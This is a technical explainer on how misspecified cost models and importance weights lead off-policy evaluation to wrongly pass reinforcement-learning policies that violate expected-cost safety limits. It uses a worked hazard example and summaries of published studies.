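# How misspecified cost models make violated safety constraints look satisfied

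## How is a safety limit checked from logged data, and what counts as a false pass?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how a decision rule would perform, using records collected under a different rule. Its main tools come from survey statistics and medical research, and machine learning researchers have since applied them to advertising, recommendation, robotics and driving. These methods let researchers learn about a new rule without running it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, list settings where running it would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal, and name safety before deployment as an important reason to make such estimates.

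In a typical safety check, an organisation uses a log of decisions made under an old rule to estimate the average harm a proposed new rule would cause, then compares the estimate with the maximum it will accept. A false pass occurs when the estimate is below this limit but the true average is above it, so the organisation adopts an unsafe rule that appears safe. This can happen even with an estimation method designed to tolerate an error in one of its components.

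### Policies, costs and limits

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $x$. Each action brings a cost $c$, a number that measures harm, such as damage to a robot or time spent outside a lane. The expected cost of the policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, q(x,a)\Big],$$

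where $q(x,a)$ is the true average cost of action $a$ in situation $x$, and the outer average runs over situations as they occur in the world. The safety constraint is

$$J(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit, the highest expected cost that a policy may have. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, use this form. Constrained reinforcement learning, their field, trains policies by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible while keeping $J$ within the limit.

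The constraint applies to an average, so it permits an occasional serious accident as long as accidents are rare enough. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard one, which forbids a violation at any step. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) points out that an expected cost can also be a probability. If the cost is 1 in an error state and 0 everywhere else, the constraint caps the chance of being in an error state.

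The check uses data recorded under a logging policy, $\mu$, to estimate the cost of a candidate policy, $\pi$, before the organisation deploys it. A false pass is a judgement that a policy meets its cost limit when its true expected cost exceeds that limit. The opposite mistake, rejecting a policy that is within the limit, wastes a usable policy but exposes nobody to excess cost.

In a simulator, a researcher can check whether a pass was false by running the policy. Gao and colleagues averaged the costs of 1,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) to get the true values to compare with their estimates. Before a real deployment, no such average exists. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) notes that formally certifying the deployed policy requires executing episodes, which may not be possible in an offline setting, where only a fixed log is available. The judgement then has to rest on an estimate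 from the log. Le and colleagues write that certifying that a policy meets its constraints "amounts to an off-policy policy evaluation problem".

### A hazard in one episode out of a hundred

In a small example with known answers, a vehicle chooses once per episode whether to go fast or slowly. One episode in 100 contains a hazard. In a hazard, the logging policy goes fast with probability 0.02, while the candidate policy always goes fast. Going fast in a hazard costs 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so 5 on average. Everything else costs 0, and the two policies act alike outside hazards. The cost limit is 0.03.

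The candidate's true expected cost is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, well over the limit. The logging policy's expected cost is 0.01 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.001, a thirtieth of the limit. Averaging the costs in the log would therefore make the vehicle look very safe.

Suppose also that someone has fitted a cost model to the log. The model predicts the expected cost of an action in a given situation. It is correct except in the one case that matters, where it predicts 1 instead of 5 because so few records cover that case.

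| Situation and action | Share of episodes, logging policy | Share of episodes, candidate policy | True average cost | Cost model's prediction | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, fast | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| Hazard, slow | 0.0098 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No hazard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column holds the importance weight, which is the candidate policy's probability of a logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of it. For going fast in a hazard, the weight is 1 / 0.02 = 50.

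### Three estimates from the same log

The log consists of $n$ records $(x_i, a_i, c_i)$, each with a situation, the action taken and the cost that followed. It does not record what the other actions would have cost in the same situation. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) describes three ways to deal with these missing costs for a single decision. The paper mostly uses rewards, but the formulas are the same for costs.

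The simplest is to trust the cost model $\hat q$ and average its predictions under the candidate policy:

$$\hat J_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\, \hat q(x_i, a).$$

In the example this gives 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 on average. The limit is 0.03, so the candidate gets a false pass. Recorded costs affect this estimate only when the model is fitted, so once the model is fixed, more data on situations will not move the estimate away from 0.01. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) points out that the model is typically fitted without reference to the candidate policy, so it may be poor in cases that are common under the candidate, even if it is accurate elsewhere.

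A second estimate does without the model and reweights the recorded costs:

$$\hat J_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

The candidate would go fast in hazards fifty times as often as the logging policy does, so each logged record of going fast in a hazard gets a weight of 50. In general, the expected value of $w\,c$ in situation $x$ is $\sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a)$. The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the expected cost under the candidate. Here the average weighted cost is 0.0002 × 50 × 5 = 0.05, the true value.

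The cancellation needs overlap, the degree to which the logging policy takes the actions that the candidate policy would take. At a minimum, the logging policy must give positive probability to every action that the candidate might take. The example barely meets this condition. A log of 10,000 episodes should contain about 100 hazards, with two fast ones among them, and the whole estimate depends on those two records.

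The third estimate starts from the model and uses the weighted records to repair it:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \hat J_{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(c_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

This is the doubly robust estimate. The sum on the right, called the correction term, is the weighted average of recorded cost minus predicted cost. In the example, only the fast hazards contribute to it. Their costs exceed the prediction by 4 on average, so the correction term averages 0.0002 × 50 × 4 = 0.04, and the estimate averages 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A log of 10,000 episodes with exactly the expected mix has two fast hazards, one that cost 10 and one that cost nothing. Their costs differ from the prediction by 9 and −1. Weighted by 50 and divided by 10,000, these differences add 0.04 to the estimate, so the candidate correctly fails the check.

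The estimate is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct. If the weights are correct, the correction term cancels the model's error on average, whatever that error is. If the model is correct, the difference between recorded and predicted cost averages zero for every action, so wrong weights add no error on average. If both are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors. Dudík and colleagues note that the other two estimates are special cases of this one. Setting the model's predictions to zero leaves the weighted average of costs, and setting the weights to zero leaves the model's estimate.

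In their 2011 paper, Dudík and colleagues tested all three estimates on nine public classification data sets. They treated a classifier as the policy and its error rate as the expected cost, which they could compute exactly because they had the full labels. They then built artificial logs by picking one label at random for each item and recording only whether that label was wrong. Over 500 repetitions, the weighted and doubly robust estimates were unbiased, the model's average had a much larger bias, and the doubly robust estimate varied less than the weighted one. This is good evidence for the method when the weights are exact and overlap is high. Every label had the same chance of being picked and no data set had more than 26 classes, so no weight could exceed 26. Classification errors are also far more common than the costly event in the hazard example, which occurs once in 10,000 logged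 episodes.

The guarantee requires the cost model, and any candidate policy trained on logs, to come from data other than the records in the correction term, so Jiang and Li suggest splitting the data. It also requires the logging probabilities. A system can record these as it acts, but many data sets lack them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) assumes a fixed data set from an unknown logging policy, in which case the denominators of any weights must also be estimated.

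In many-step problems, the cost is a sum over an episode, and each action affects which situations come next. The weight for a step therefore becomes the product of the ratios for all steps so far, and the variance of the weighted estimate can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps. Jiang and Li's doubly robust version applies the single-decision formula recursively from the last step, counting the corrected estimate of later costs as part of the current step's cost.

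### Why an error in cost differs from an error in reward

Errors of the same size do different damage in reward and cost estimates, even though the algebra is identical, because people use the two numbers differently. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *COptiDICE* that a reward estimate mainly serves to improve a policy, and for that it may be enough to rank the actions correctly. With a cost constraint, the designer relies on the estimated value itself. They also found that keeping the plain cost estimate under the limit can lead to violations once the policy runs in the real environment.

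The faulty cost model in the hazard example predicts 1 for going fast and 0 for going slowly, so it ranks the two actions correctly. Someone who used it only to choose the lower-cost action in a hazard could do so without noticing the fault. The fault matters when the estimated cost is compared with the limit of 0.03. The estimate is 0.01 times the model's prediction for going fast in a hazard, so any prediction up to 3, not just this model's 1, produces a false pass. Any prediction above 3 gives the right verdict, even though 3.1 is still far from the true cost of 5.

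Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe the same sensitivity during training in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Many methods subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a multiplier times the amount by which estimated cost exceeds the limit. They raise the multiplier when the estimate is over the limit and lower it when the estimate is under. If the true cost is over the limit but the estimate is under it, the multiplier falls when it should rise, which weakens the penalty for unsafe behaviour. In the idealised problem, the best multiplier is infinite when cost is over the limit and zero when it is under, so a slight error near the limit can switch it from one to the other.

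The direction of the error matters as well as its size. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) describes a check similar to the one above, but with a floor on reward as the threshold. The method trains a recommendation policy on one part of a log and tests on another whether it beats that floor with high probability. If the estimate comes out too low, the method regularises the policy more strongly, which loses some reward. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) similarly uses a doubly robust estimate to compute a lower confidence bound on the reward of a new policy for a coding agent before any live trial. A low estimate is cautious when checking a floor on reward but dangerous when checking a ceiling on cost. A technique that pulls estimates towards zero is therefore conservative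 for the recommender but makes the vehicle's cost limit easier to pass. The cautious choice for a cost limit is an upper confidence bound, a number computed from data that should exceed the true cost with a stated probability.

Gao and colleagues argue that underestimating cost does more harm than overestimating reward, the better-known problem in reinforcement learning, because it makes actions that break the constraint look safe, so training selects them. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) name bias in the estimate of cumulative cost as one of two reasons why methods that learn from other policies' data violate their constraints.

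In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a cost model on pairs of language model answers to the same prompt, with a label for the more harmful answer. If $C(x,y)$ is the modelled cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the fitted probability that $y$ is more harmful than $y'$ depends only on the difference $C(x,y) - C(x,y')$. Adding 3 to the cost of every answer would therefore fit the labels equally well but raise the average cost by 3, while the safety limit stayed fixed. The comparisons determine the order of answers to one prompt and the differences between their costs, but not the overall level of the costs. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out.

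Their safety test then computes an upper confidence bound on the average modelled cost over held-out prompts and releases the language model only if the bound is within the limit. The bound accounts for sampling noise, but the proof doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses. In 30 trials with a small model, the method never returned an unsafe solution, but "unsafe" was again defined by the modelled cost, so the trials could not have revealed a false pass in the sense defined above. A comparison on 100 new prompts provides more independent evidence. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more harmless than those of Safe RLHF in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, with ties in the rest. This is evidence that the new method is safer than Safe RLHF, but it doesn't show whether either method keeps actual harm within a limit.

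## Why do learned cost models predict too little cost for rare, costly events?

The cost model in the hazard example predicts a cost of 1 for going fast in a hazard, but the true average is 5. Such underestimates are common for rare, costly events. Some come from ordinary choices in fitting the model, and better fitting can fix them. Others come from how organisations collect their logs, and no fitting method can recover costs missing from the data.

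### Shrinkage towards the common value

A model fitted to very few records fits their random noise as closely as their real pattern. *To tune or not to tune*, a study of logistic regression (a model that predicts the probability that an event happens), notes that the usual coefficient estimates become very unstable in small or sparse data and tend to be too far from zero. Statisticians therefore add regularisation, a penalty that pulls fitted values towards a default. Nearly every record in a cost log has a cost of 0, so the default is usually at or near 0.

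The effect is easy to compute for one situation and action. Suppose the log holds $m$ records of it with average cost $\bar c$, and the modeller chooses the prediction $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^m (c_i - f)^2 + k f^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f = m\bar c/(m+k)$. The penalty therefore does the same thing as adding $k$ invented records, or pseudo-records, with a cost of zero. With four pseudo-records and one real record of average cost 5, the prediction is 5/5 = 1, as in the running example. (A single real record costs either 10 or 0, so the prediction is either 2 or 0, and 1 on average.)

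The same four pseudo-records have almost no effect on the prediction for episodes without a hazard, because a log of 10,000 episodes contains about 9,900 of those. The model's estimate gives the right verdict only when its prediction for fast hazards is above 3, which requires at least seven fast hazards in the log. Collecting seven takes about 35,000 episodes on average.

Shrinkage is still a sensible choice by the usual standard of accuracy, squared error. With one record, the unshrunk prediction is 10 or 0, and its average squared distance from the truth is 25. The shrunk prediction is 2 or 0, which lowers that average to 17. But with shrinkage the candidate would never fail, whereas it would fail half the time without it.

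A coarse model has a similar effect, even without a penalty. If its inputs don't distinguish fast from slow driving in a hazard, it predicts the average cost over all logged hazards, which is 0.0002 × 5 / 0.01 = 0.1. The candidate's estimated cost is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as the logging policy's cost.

### The loss function

More data removes shrinkage, but it does not fix a badly chosen loss function (the measure of error that fitting minimizes). Suppose an action costs 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, so its true average cost is 1, and let $f$ be the predicted cost.

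With squared error, the expected loss of predicting $f$ is $0.99f^2 + 0.01(100-f)^2$. Its derivative is $2f - 2$, so the best prediction is 1, the true average.

With absolute error, the expected loss for a prediction $f$ between 0 and 100 is $0.99f + 0.01(100-f) = 1 + 0.98f$. This grows with $f$, so the best prediction is 0. In general, the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median cost is zero whenever the costly event happens less than half the time.

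Huber loss is a compromise that many practitioners use to keep a few extreme records from destabilising training. With a threshold of 1, it equals half the squared error for errors up to 1, and the absolute error minus one half beyond that. For $f$ between 0 and 1, the expected loss is

$$0.99\,\frac{f^2}{2} + 0.01\,(100 - f - 0.5),$$

with derivative $0.99f - 0.01$. The best prediction is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, a hundredth of the true average. The 100 has dropped out of the derivative. A crash that cost a million would get the same prediction, because beyond the threshold the loss responds only to the direction of the error.

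Transforming the costs can also make predictions too low. When costs are very uneven, some modellers fit a model to $\log(1+c)$ using squared error, then convert the prediction back. In this case the result is about 0.047, less than a twentieth of the true average.

The hazard example is a borderline case because going fast in a hazard costs 10 exactly half the time. Under Huber loss with a threshold of 1, every prediction from 1 to 9 has the same expected loss. The faulty prediction of 1 therefore scores as well as the true average of 5, however many records the log contains.

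A loss function can also push predictions upward. *LexiSafe* (2026), a method for training safe policies from fixed logs, uses an asymmetric loss to avoid underestimating the expected future cost of a situation. If squared errors count nine times as much when the prediction is too low as when it is too high, the best prediction for the 1% event is about 8.3. This errs on the safe side, but it overestimates the expected cost by a factor of about eight.

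### Small-sample bias in predicting rare events

Predictions of yes-or-no events such as crashes can have a further bias. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, found that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars and epidemics, even with thousands of records. One of their data sets had 303,814 records of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war.

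Their explanation is that a log with thousands of non-events and only a handful of events gives good evidence of how risky a situation can look without an event following, but much weaker evidence of how safe a situation can look before one. The safest-looking event in a small sample always looks at least as risky as the safest-looking event in the whole population, and usually more so. The fitted boundary between events and non-events therefore moves too far towards the risky side, and the model assigns too little probability to events.

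For a simple model with one input, whose coefficient is fixed at 1, King and Zeng derived a rough formula for the bias of the constant term $\beta_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_0 - \beta_0] \approx \frac{\bar p - 0.5}{n\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $\bar p$ the average event probability. When events are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the expected number of events. The constant is on the scale of log odds, so a bias of −0.02 lowers a small probability by about 2%.

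The formula supports Allison's (2012) point in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the problem is a small number of events, not rarity itself. At an event rate of 2%, he considers 20 events in 1,000 records a problem, but says 200 in 10,000 may be fine and 2,000 in 100,000 certainly are. The formula gives underestimates of about 2.4%, 0.24% and 0.02% for these cases. For the hazard example, with one expected costly event in 10,000 episodes, it gives almost 40%, although the approximation is too rough to trust much with so few events.

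King and Zeng also ran simulations with one normally distributed input and 1,000 data sets per setting. They compared ordinary logistic regression with their corrected method at 31 values of the input and recorded the largest gap in predicted probability. With events in 2.8% of records, the gap averaged about 3 percentage points for 500 records and 1 point for 2,000. With events in only 0.15% of records, it was still 1.8 points for 20,000. These gaps measure how much the two methods differ, not how far either is from the true probability. Part of each gap comes from King and Zeng's adjustment for uncertainty in the coefficients, which they show reduces the squared error of the predictions but makes them too high on average.

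The direction of the bias is also less certain than the headline finding suggests. Once the coefficients are free of bias, the uncorrected probabilities are slightly too high on average, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. In the simulations, the constant term was too low but the slope was usually too steep, which raises predictions for the riskiest situations. A candidate policy may enter those situations more often. Small-sample bias is therefore probably a minor cause of false passes unless the log contains only a handful of events, whereas shrinkage can remove 80% of a cost in the same data.

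### Logs that leave out the violations

A cautious logging policy avoids costly situations, a human supervisor steps in before harm occurs, and a safety monitor ends an episode at the first sign of trouble. These are good practices, but they keep costly outcomes out of the log. In the extreme case, the log contains no cost at all. A model fitted by squared error then predicts zero everywhere, and the weighted costs and the correction term are also zero. As a result, all three estimates from the previous section give every candidate an expected cost of zero.

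Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data*, studied how existing methods behave with such logs. In their motivating example, an operator stops a robot whenever it comes close to an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, but without the operator the robot's momentum would have carried it into a collision. They call such states safe but infeasible, because a violation is unavoidable within a few steps. A cost model fitted to the log cannot distinguish them from states that are safe to stay in.

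They used 17 simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In 12 of them robots navigate around hazards, and in the other 5 robots must keep below a speed limit. They removed every unsafe record from the logs, trained several existing methods on the rest, and ran the resulting policies. They counted a policy as safe on a task if its average cost divided by 10 was at most 1.

The same team's method, PROCO, uses knowledge from outside the log. A language model reads a description of the safety rule and writes a cost function that is stricter than the rule. The researchers test this function on 100 unsafe records set aside for each task, and ask the model to revise it until it flags all of these and between 10% and 30% of the safe records. A second model, fitted to the log, then simulates the results of slightly altered actions, and the simulated violations become training data. The table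 compares three existing methods with and without PROCO.

| Method | Average cost, violation-free log | Tasks safe | Average cost with PROCO | Tasks safe with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

With this improvement, FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale set by the lowest and highest rewards in the logs. Including a few real violations in the data did not solve the problem either. When Xue and colleagues put back a random 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR alone still had an average cost of about 7 in each of three draws, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO.

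These are costs of trained policies, so they do not isolate a cost model's error on a fixed candidate. Training can also push a policy towards actions whose cost the model underestimates. Behaviour cloning avoids that complication because it imitates the logged actions and uses no cost model. Its average cost was 4.44 and it was safe on none of the 17 tasks, although every record it imitated had zero cost. Imperfect imitation explains some of this, but a log with zero cost is still weak evidence that the logged behaviour would stay safe if nobody removed or interrupted the bad episodes.

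Learned dynamics models, such as the one PROCO uses for its simulations, predict the next situation rather than the cost, and they can miss rare events by averaging over outcomes. Suppose braking stops a vehicle 2 metres short of an obstacle 99% of the time, but in the other 1% of cases, on ice, the vehicle ends up 8 metres past it. A model fitted by squared error predicts the average, 1.9 metres short, so its simulations contain no collision and no cost. A model that predicts a normal distribution with the correct mean and spread gives a collision a probability of almost 3%, above the true 1%, but gives a slide of 8 metres past the obstacle a probability of practically zero. Xue and colleagues found that longer simulations made safety worse in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, but not in the speed-limit tasks. This is consistent with errors accumulating from step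 to step, but their experiments do not show whether averaging out rare events made safety worse.

Early termination creates a somewhat different problem. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) consider logs in which a supervisor stops each unsafe episode at the first violation, so the log has a cost of 1 at that step and 0 at every earlier step. They generated 5,000 episodes of simulated highway driving with policies that ignored safety or, in some data sets, acted at random, and cut each episode when the car came too close to another vehicle. They then trained a model of future cost directly on these labels, and it predicted almost no cost when the car was already dangerously close to others.

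Gelo and colleagues prove that the stop labels are sufficient in principle, because spreading an episode's cost over its earlier steps without changing the total doesn't change which policies meet the limit. The near-zero predictions are therefore a failure of fitting, in which the cost at the last step did not propagate back to the steps that led to it. To fix this, they train a second model to predict an episode's total cost from its opening steps, and assign to each step the change in that prediction. They report that violation rates fell roughly fivefold in highway driving and a robot-arm task. The evidence for the near-zero predictions is a heat map from the driving task, which shows where the error occurs but doesn't measure its size.

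Spreading the recorded cost over earlier steps cannot recover the cost of events that would have happened after the stop. If a car would have had three near-collisions but the monitor ended the episode at the first, the logged cost is 1 instead of 3.

### Costs that nobody recorded

Some harm never gets logged. A sensor may not detect it, the report may arrive after the log closes, or the person harmed may have no way to report it. Gelo and colleagues point out that logs collected without safety instrumentation lack cost labels, and that having experts label every step afterwards is impractical at scale.

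Suppose only one in five costly outcomes in the hazard example is recorded, and the rest are logged with a cost of 0. The recorded average for going fast in a hazard is then 1, so a cost model that predicts 1 fits the log perfectly. The weighted estimate averages 0.0002 × 50 × 1 = 0.01. The correction term averages zero because recorded and predicted costs agree on average, so the doubly robust estimate is also 0.01, while the true cost is still 0.05.

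More generally, let $r(x,a)$ be the share of the cost of action $a$ in situation $x$ that reaches the log. With exact weights, the weighted and doubly robust estimates have the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\, q(x,a)\Big].$$

The importance weights correct for how often the logging policy took each action, not for $r$. A missing cost is recorded as 0, so multiplying it by the weight of 50 still gives 0. In the example, any share up to 60% produces a false pass on average. A larger log makes this worse because it narrows the uncertainty around the wrong number.

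Human intervention can have the same effect as missing records. If a supervisor prevents four out of five costly outcomes after the vehicle has chosen to go fast, the average cost in the log is again 1. That average is correct for a candidate that will run under the same supervisor, but the correct average is 5 if the candidate will run alone.

Gelo and colleagues tested their method with wrong labels, but their tests are weak evidence about unrecorded costs. In one test, they moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps. In another, they flipped the labels of a random 20% of episodes, so some unsafe episodes counted as safe and some safe ones as unsafe. Their method's violation rate changed less than those of the two methods they compared it with. But random flips can raise or lower the recorded cost, while missing records can only lower it. In a log where 1% of episodes are unsafe, flipping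 20% of the labels would raise the recorded share of unsafe episodes to almost 21%, which would make a policy look far more dangerous than it is.

### When cost models do not predict too little

A learned cost model can be free of any systematic tendency to predict too much or too little cost. This is the case when the log records every cost and has plenty of records of each relevant case, and the model is flexible enough to represent the true costs and is fitted by squared error with little regularisation.

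Shrinkage can also raise predictions. Suppose the default is the log's average cost, which is 1. If a rare, careful action costs nothing and has one real record and four pseudo-records at the default, its predicted cost is 0.8. A candidate that favours such actions would look more costly than it is and might wrongly fail the check. Shrinkage towards an average makes a candidate look too safe only when it takes rare actions that cost more than average.

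Deliberately oversampling events also causes overprediction. Because events carry most of the information, King and Zeng recommend collecting all of them and only a small sample of non-events, then correcting the fitted constant. If events make up 1% of the population but half of the training sample, skipping the correction makes the predicted odds 99 times too high.

Firth's method, one remedy for small-sample bias in logistic regression, also overestimates the probability of rare events. It adds a penalty that removes most of the bias in the coefficients. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* explains that the method pulls predicted probabilities towards 0.5, which hardly matters when events and non-events are balanced but becomes apparent when events are rare. In a model with only a constant, the method is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to the data. One event in 1,000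 records then gives a prediction of 1.5/1,001, about 50% above the observed rate. *Solutions to problems of nonexistence of parameter estimates and sparse data bias* describes a correction that keeps the other coefficients and refits the constant so that the average prediction equals the observed rate. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model-Based Regression Standardization* (2026) applies the same correction to estimates for rare diseases, where Firth's method had given higher values than the standard fit.

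Several recent methods are designed to overestimate cost. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, generate artificial examples of unsafe and unfamiliar actions and train their cost model to overestimate the cost of these. Guo and colleagues also start from a deliberately pessimistic cost model. Such pessimism is not always enough. When Xue and colleagues tested methods on violation-free logs, CCAC, which relies on conservative cost estimates, had the highest average cost in their main comparison (12.55), although a single task with a cost of 97 accounts for nearly half of that average.

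### Why validation on the log misses the error

Modellers usually test a model on records held out from fitting. Those records come from the same log, so they contain each situation and action as often as the logging policy produced it. In the hazard example, the model underestimates cost by 4 in a share of 0.0002 of logged episodes, so its average shortfall on the log is 0.0002 × 4 = 0.0008 per episode. Under the candidate policy, the share is 0.01 and the average shortfall is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, which is 50 times the shortfall on the log.

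A shortfall of 0.0008 is also very hard to detect. Suppose the modeller holds out 2,000 of 10,000 episodes and compares the faulty model with a perfect one by squared error. About 67% of such samples contain no fast hazard, so both models have zero error. If a sample contains one fast hazard and its cost was zero, the faulty model has the lower error, because its prediction of 1 is closer to 0 than the correct prediction of 5. Overall, the perfect model has the lower error in only about 18% of samples, and the faulty one in about 15%.

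Comparing averages does not help much more. Over 10,000 episodes, the faulty model predicts a total cost of 2, and the recorded total is 10 on average. But the recorded total has a standard deviation of about 10, so a gap of 8 could easily be due to chance. Some models pass such a check automatically. King and Zeng note that the standard way of fitting logistic regression forces the average predicted probability to equal the observed event rate. Adding 0.0008 to every prediction here would likewise make the averages on the log match exactly, but it would raise the candidate's estimated cost only from 0.01 to 0.0108.

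Dynamics models have the same weakness. Xue and colleagues trained seven models and kept the five with the lowest prediction error on a held-out fifth of the violation-free log. Because the held-out data contains no transitions into a violation, this test can only measure how well the models predict safe driving or walking.

The modeller could instead multiply each validation error by its importance weight, so that the test reflects the candidate's behaviour. But the weighted errors form the correction term of the doubly robust estimate, so the test would depend on the same two or so fast hazards.

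## What error remains when the cost model and the weights are both wrong?

In the hazard example, the doubly robust estimate is right on average because its weight of 50 is exact. If the log lacks the logging probabilities, the weight depends on an estimate of how often the logging policy went fast in a hazard. In applications such as web search and advertising, Dudík and colleagues expect this to be much easier to estimate than outcomes are to model, but they note that engineering constraints rarely allow a perfect estimate. So in practice, the cost model and the weights are often both somewhat wrong.

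### The average error is a product

The estimated logging probability is $\hat\mu$, the weight used is $\hat w = \pi/\hat\mu$, and the true weight is $w = \pi/\mu$. As before, the cost model and the estimated probabilities come from data other than the records in the correction term.

In situation $x$, the logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a \mid x)$. The recorded cost then exceeds the predicted cost by $q - \hat q$ on average, and the correction term multiplies this difference by $\hat w$. The average of the doubly robust estimate is therefore

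$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\text{DR}}] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi\,\hat q\Big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \mu\,\hat w\,(q-\hat q)\Big].$$

The true expected cost is the model's estimate plus the model's average shortfall under the candidate policy:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi\,\hat q\Big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi\,(q-\hat q)\Big].$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the model's estimate and leaves

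$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\text{DR}}] - J = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a (\mu\,\hat w - \pi)\,(q-\hat q)\Big].$$

Wherever the logging policy sometimes takes the candidate's action, $\mu = \pi/w$, so the error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\text{DR}}] - J = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\Big(\frac{\hat w(x,a)}{w(x,a)} - 1\Big)\big(q(x,a)-\hat q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

The first factor is the relative error of the weight, and the second is how much the model underpredicts the cost. Dudík and colleagues describe the two errors in the same terms, using an additive error for the model and the ratio $\mu/\hat\mu$, which equals $\hat w/w$, for the weight.

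If either factor is zero for every action the candidate takes, the average error is zero, which is called double robustness. If neither is zero, the sign of the error depends on both. The error is negative, so the candidate looks safer than it is, when the weights are too small where the model underpredicts cost or too large where it overpredicts cost. The other two combinations make the candidate look more dangerous than it is.

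If the model never overpredicts, weights that are too small can at worst remove the whole correction and leave the model's own shortfall, because a weight cannot fall below zero. The error from weights that are too large has no such limit. Tan (2007) points out in *Comment* that estimating a logging probability of 0.01 as 0.001 is an error of only 0.009, but it makes the weight ten times too large.

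Where the logging policy never takes an action that the candidate would take, $\mu$ is zero and the true weight is undefined. The version of the formula with $\mu\,\hat w - \pi$ still applies, but its first factor becomes $-\pi$, so the model's whole error remains whatever $\hat w$ is. If the logging policy had never gone fast in a hazard, the doubly robust estimate would be 0.01 on average, the same as the model's estimate.

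### When the error produces a false pass

A false pass occurs on average when the true cost is over the limit and the estimate falls short of it by at least the excess:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi\Big(1-\frac{\hat w}{w}\Big)(q-\hat q)\Big] \;\ge\; J - d \;>\; 0.$$

A very small error can therefore produce a false pass when a candidate barely exceeds its limit, but a larger excess requires a larger error. In the hazard example, the excess is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02.

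Suppose someone estimates that the logging policy goes fast in 5% of hazards, when the true figure is 2%. The weight is then 1/0.05 = 20 instead of 50, so the correction term recovers only 40% of the model's shortfall of 0.04. The estimate averages 0.01 + 0.0002 × 20 × 4 = 0.026, and the candidate wrongly passes. This is 0.024 below the true cost of 0.05, which matches the error given by the formula, 0.01 × (0.4 − 1) × (5 − 1) = −0.024. The weighted average of costs uses the same wrong weight and also passes the candidate, at 0.0002 × 20 × 5 = 0.02.

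The estimate is at or below the limit whenever the weight is 25 or less, so the candidate passes if the estimated logging probability is at least twice the true one. An error that large is easy to make when only two of 100 logged hazards are fast. If a modeller regularises the estimated probability by adding six pseudo-records, three fast and three slow, it becomes 5/106, or about 0.047. The weight is then about 21 and the estimate about 0.027. Lighter regularisation changes the weight less. Adding half a fast record and half a slow one, as Firth's method does in a model with only a constant, gives a weight of about 40 and an estimate of about 0.042, so the candidate still fails.

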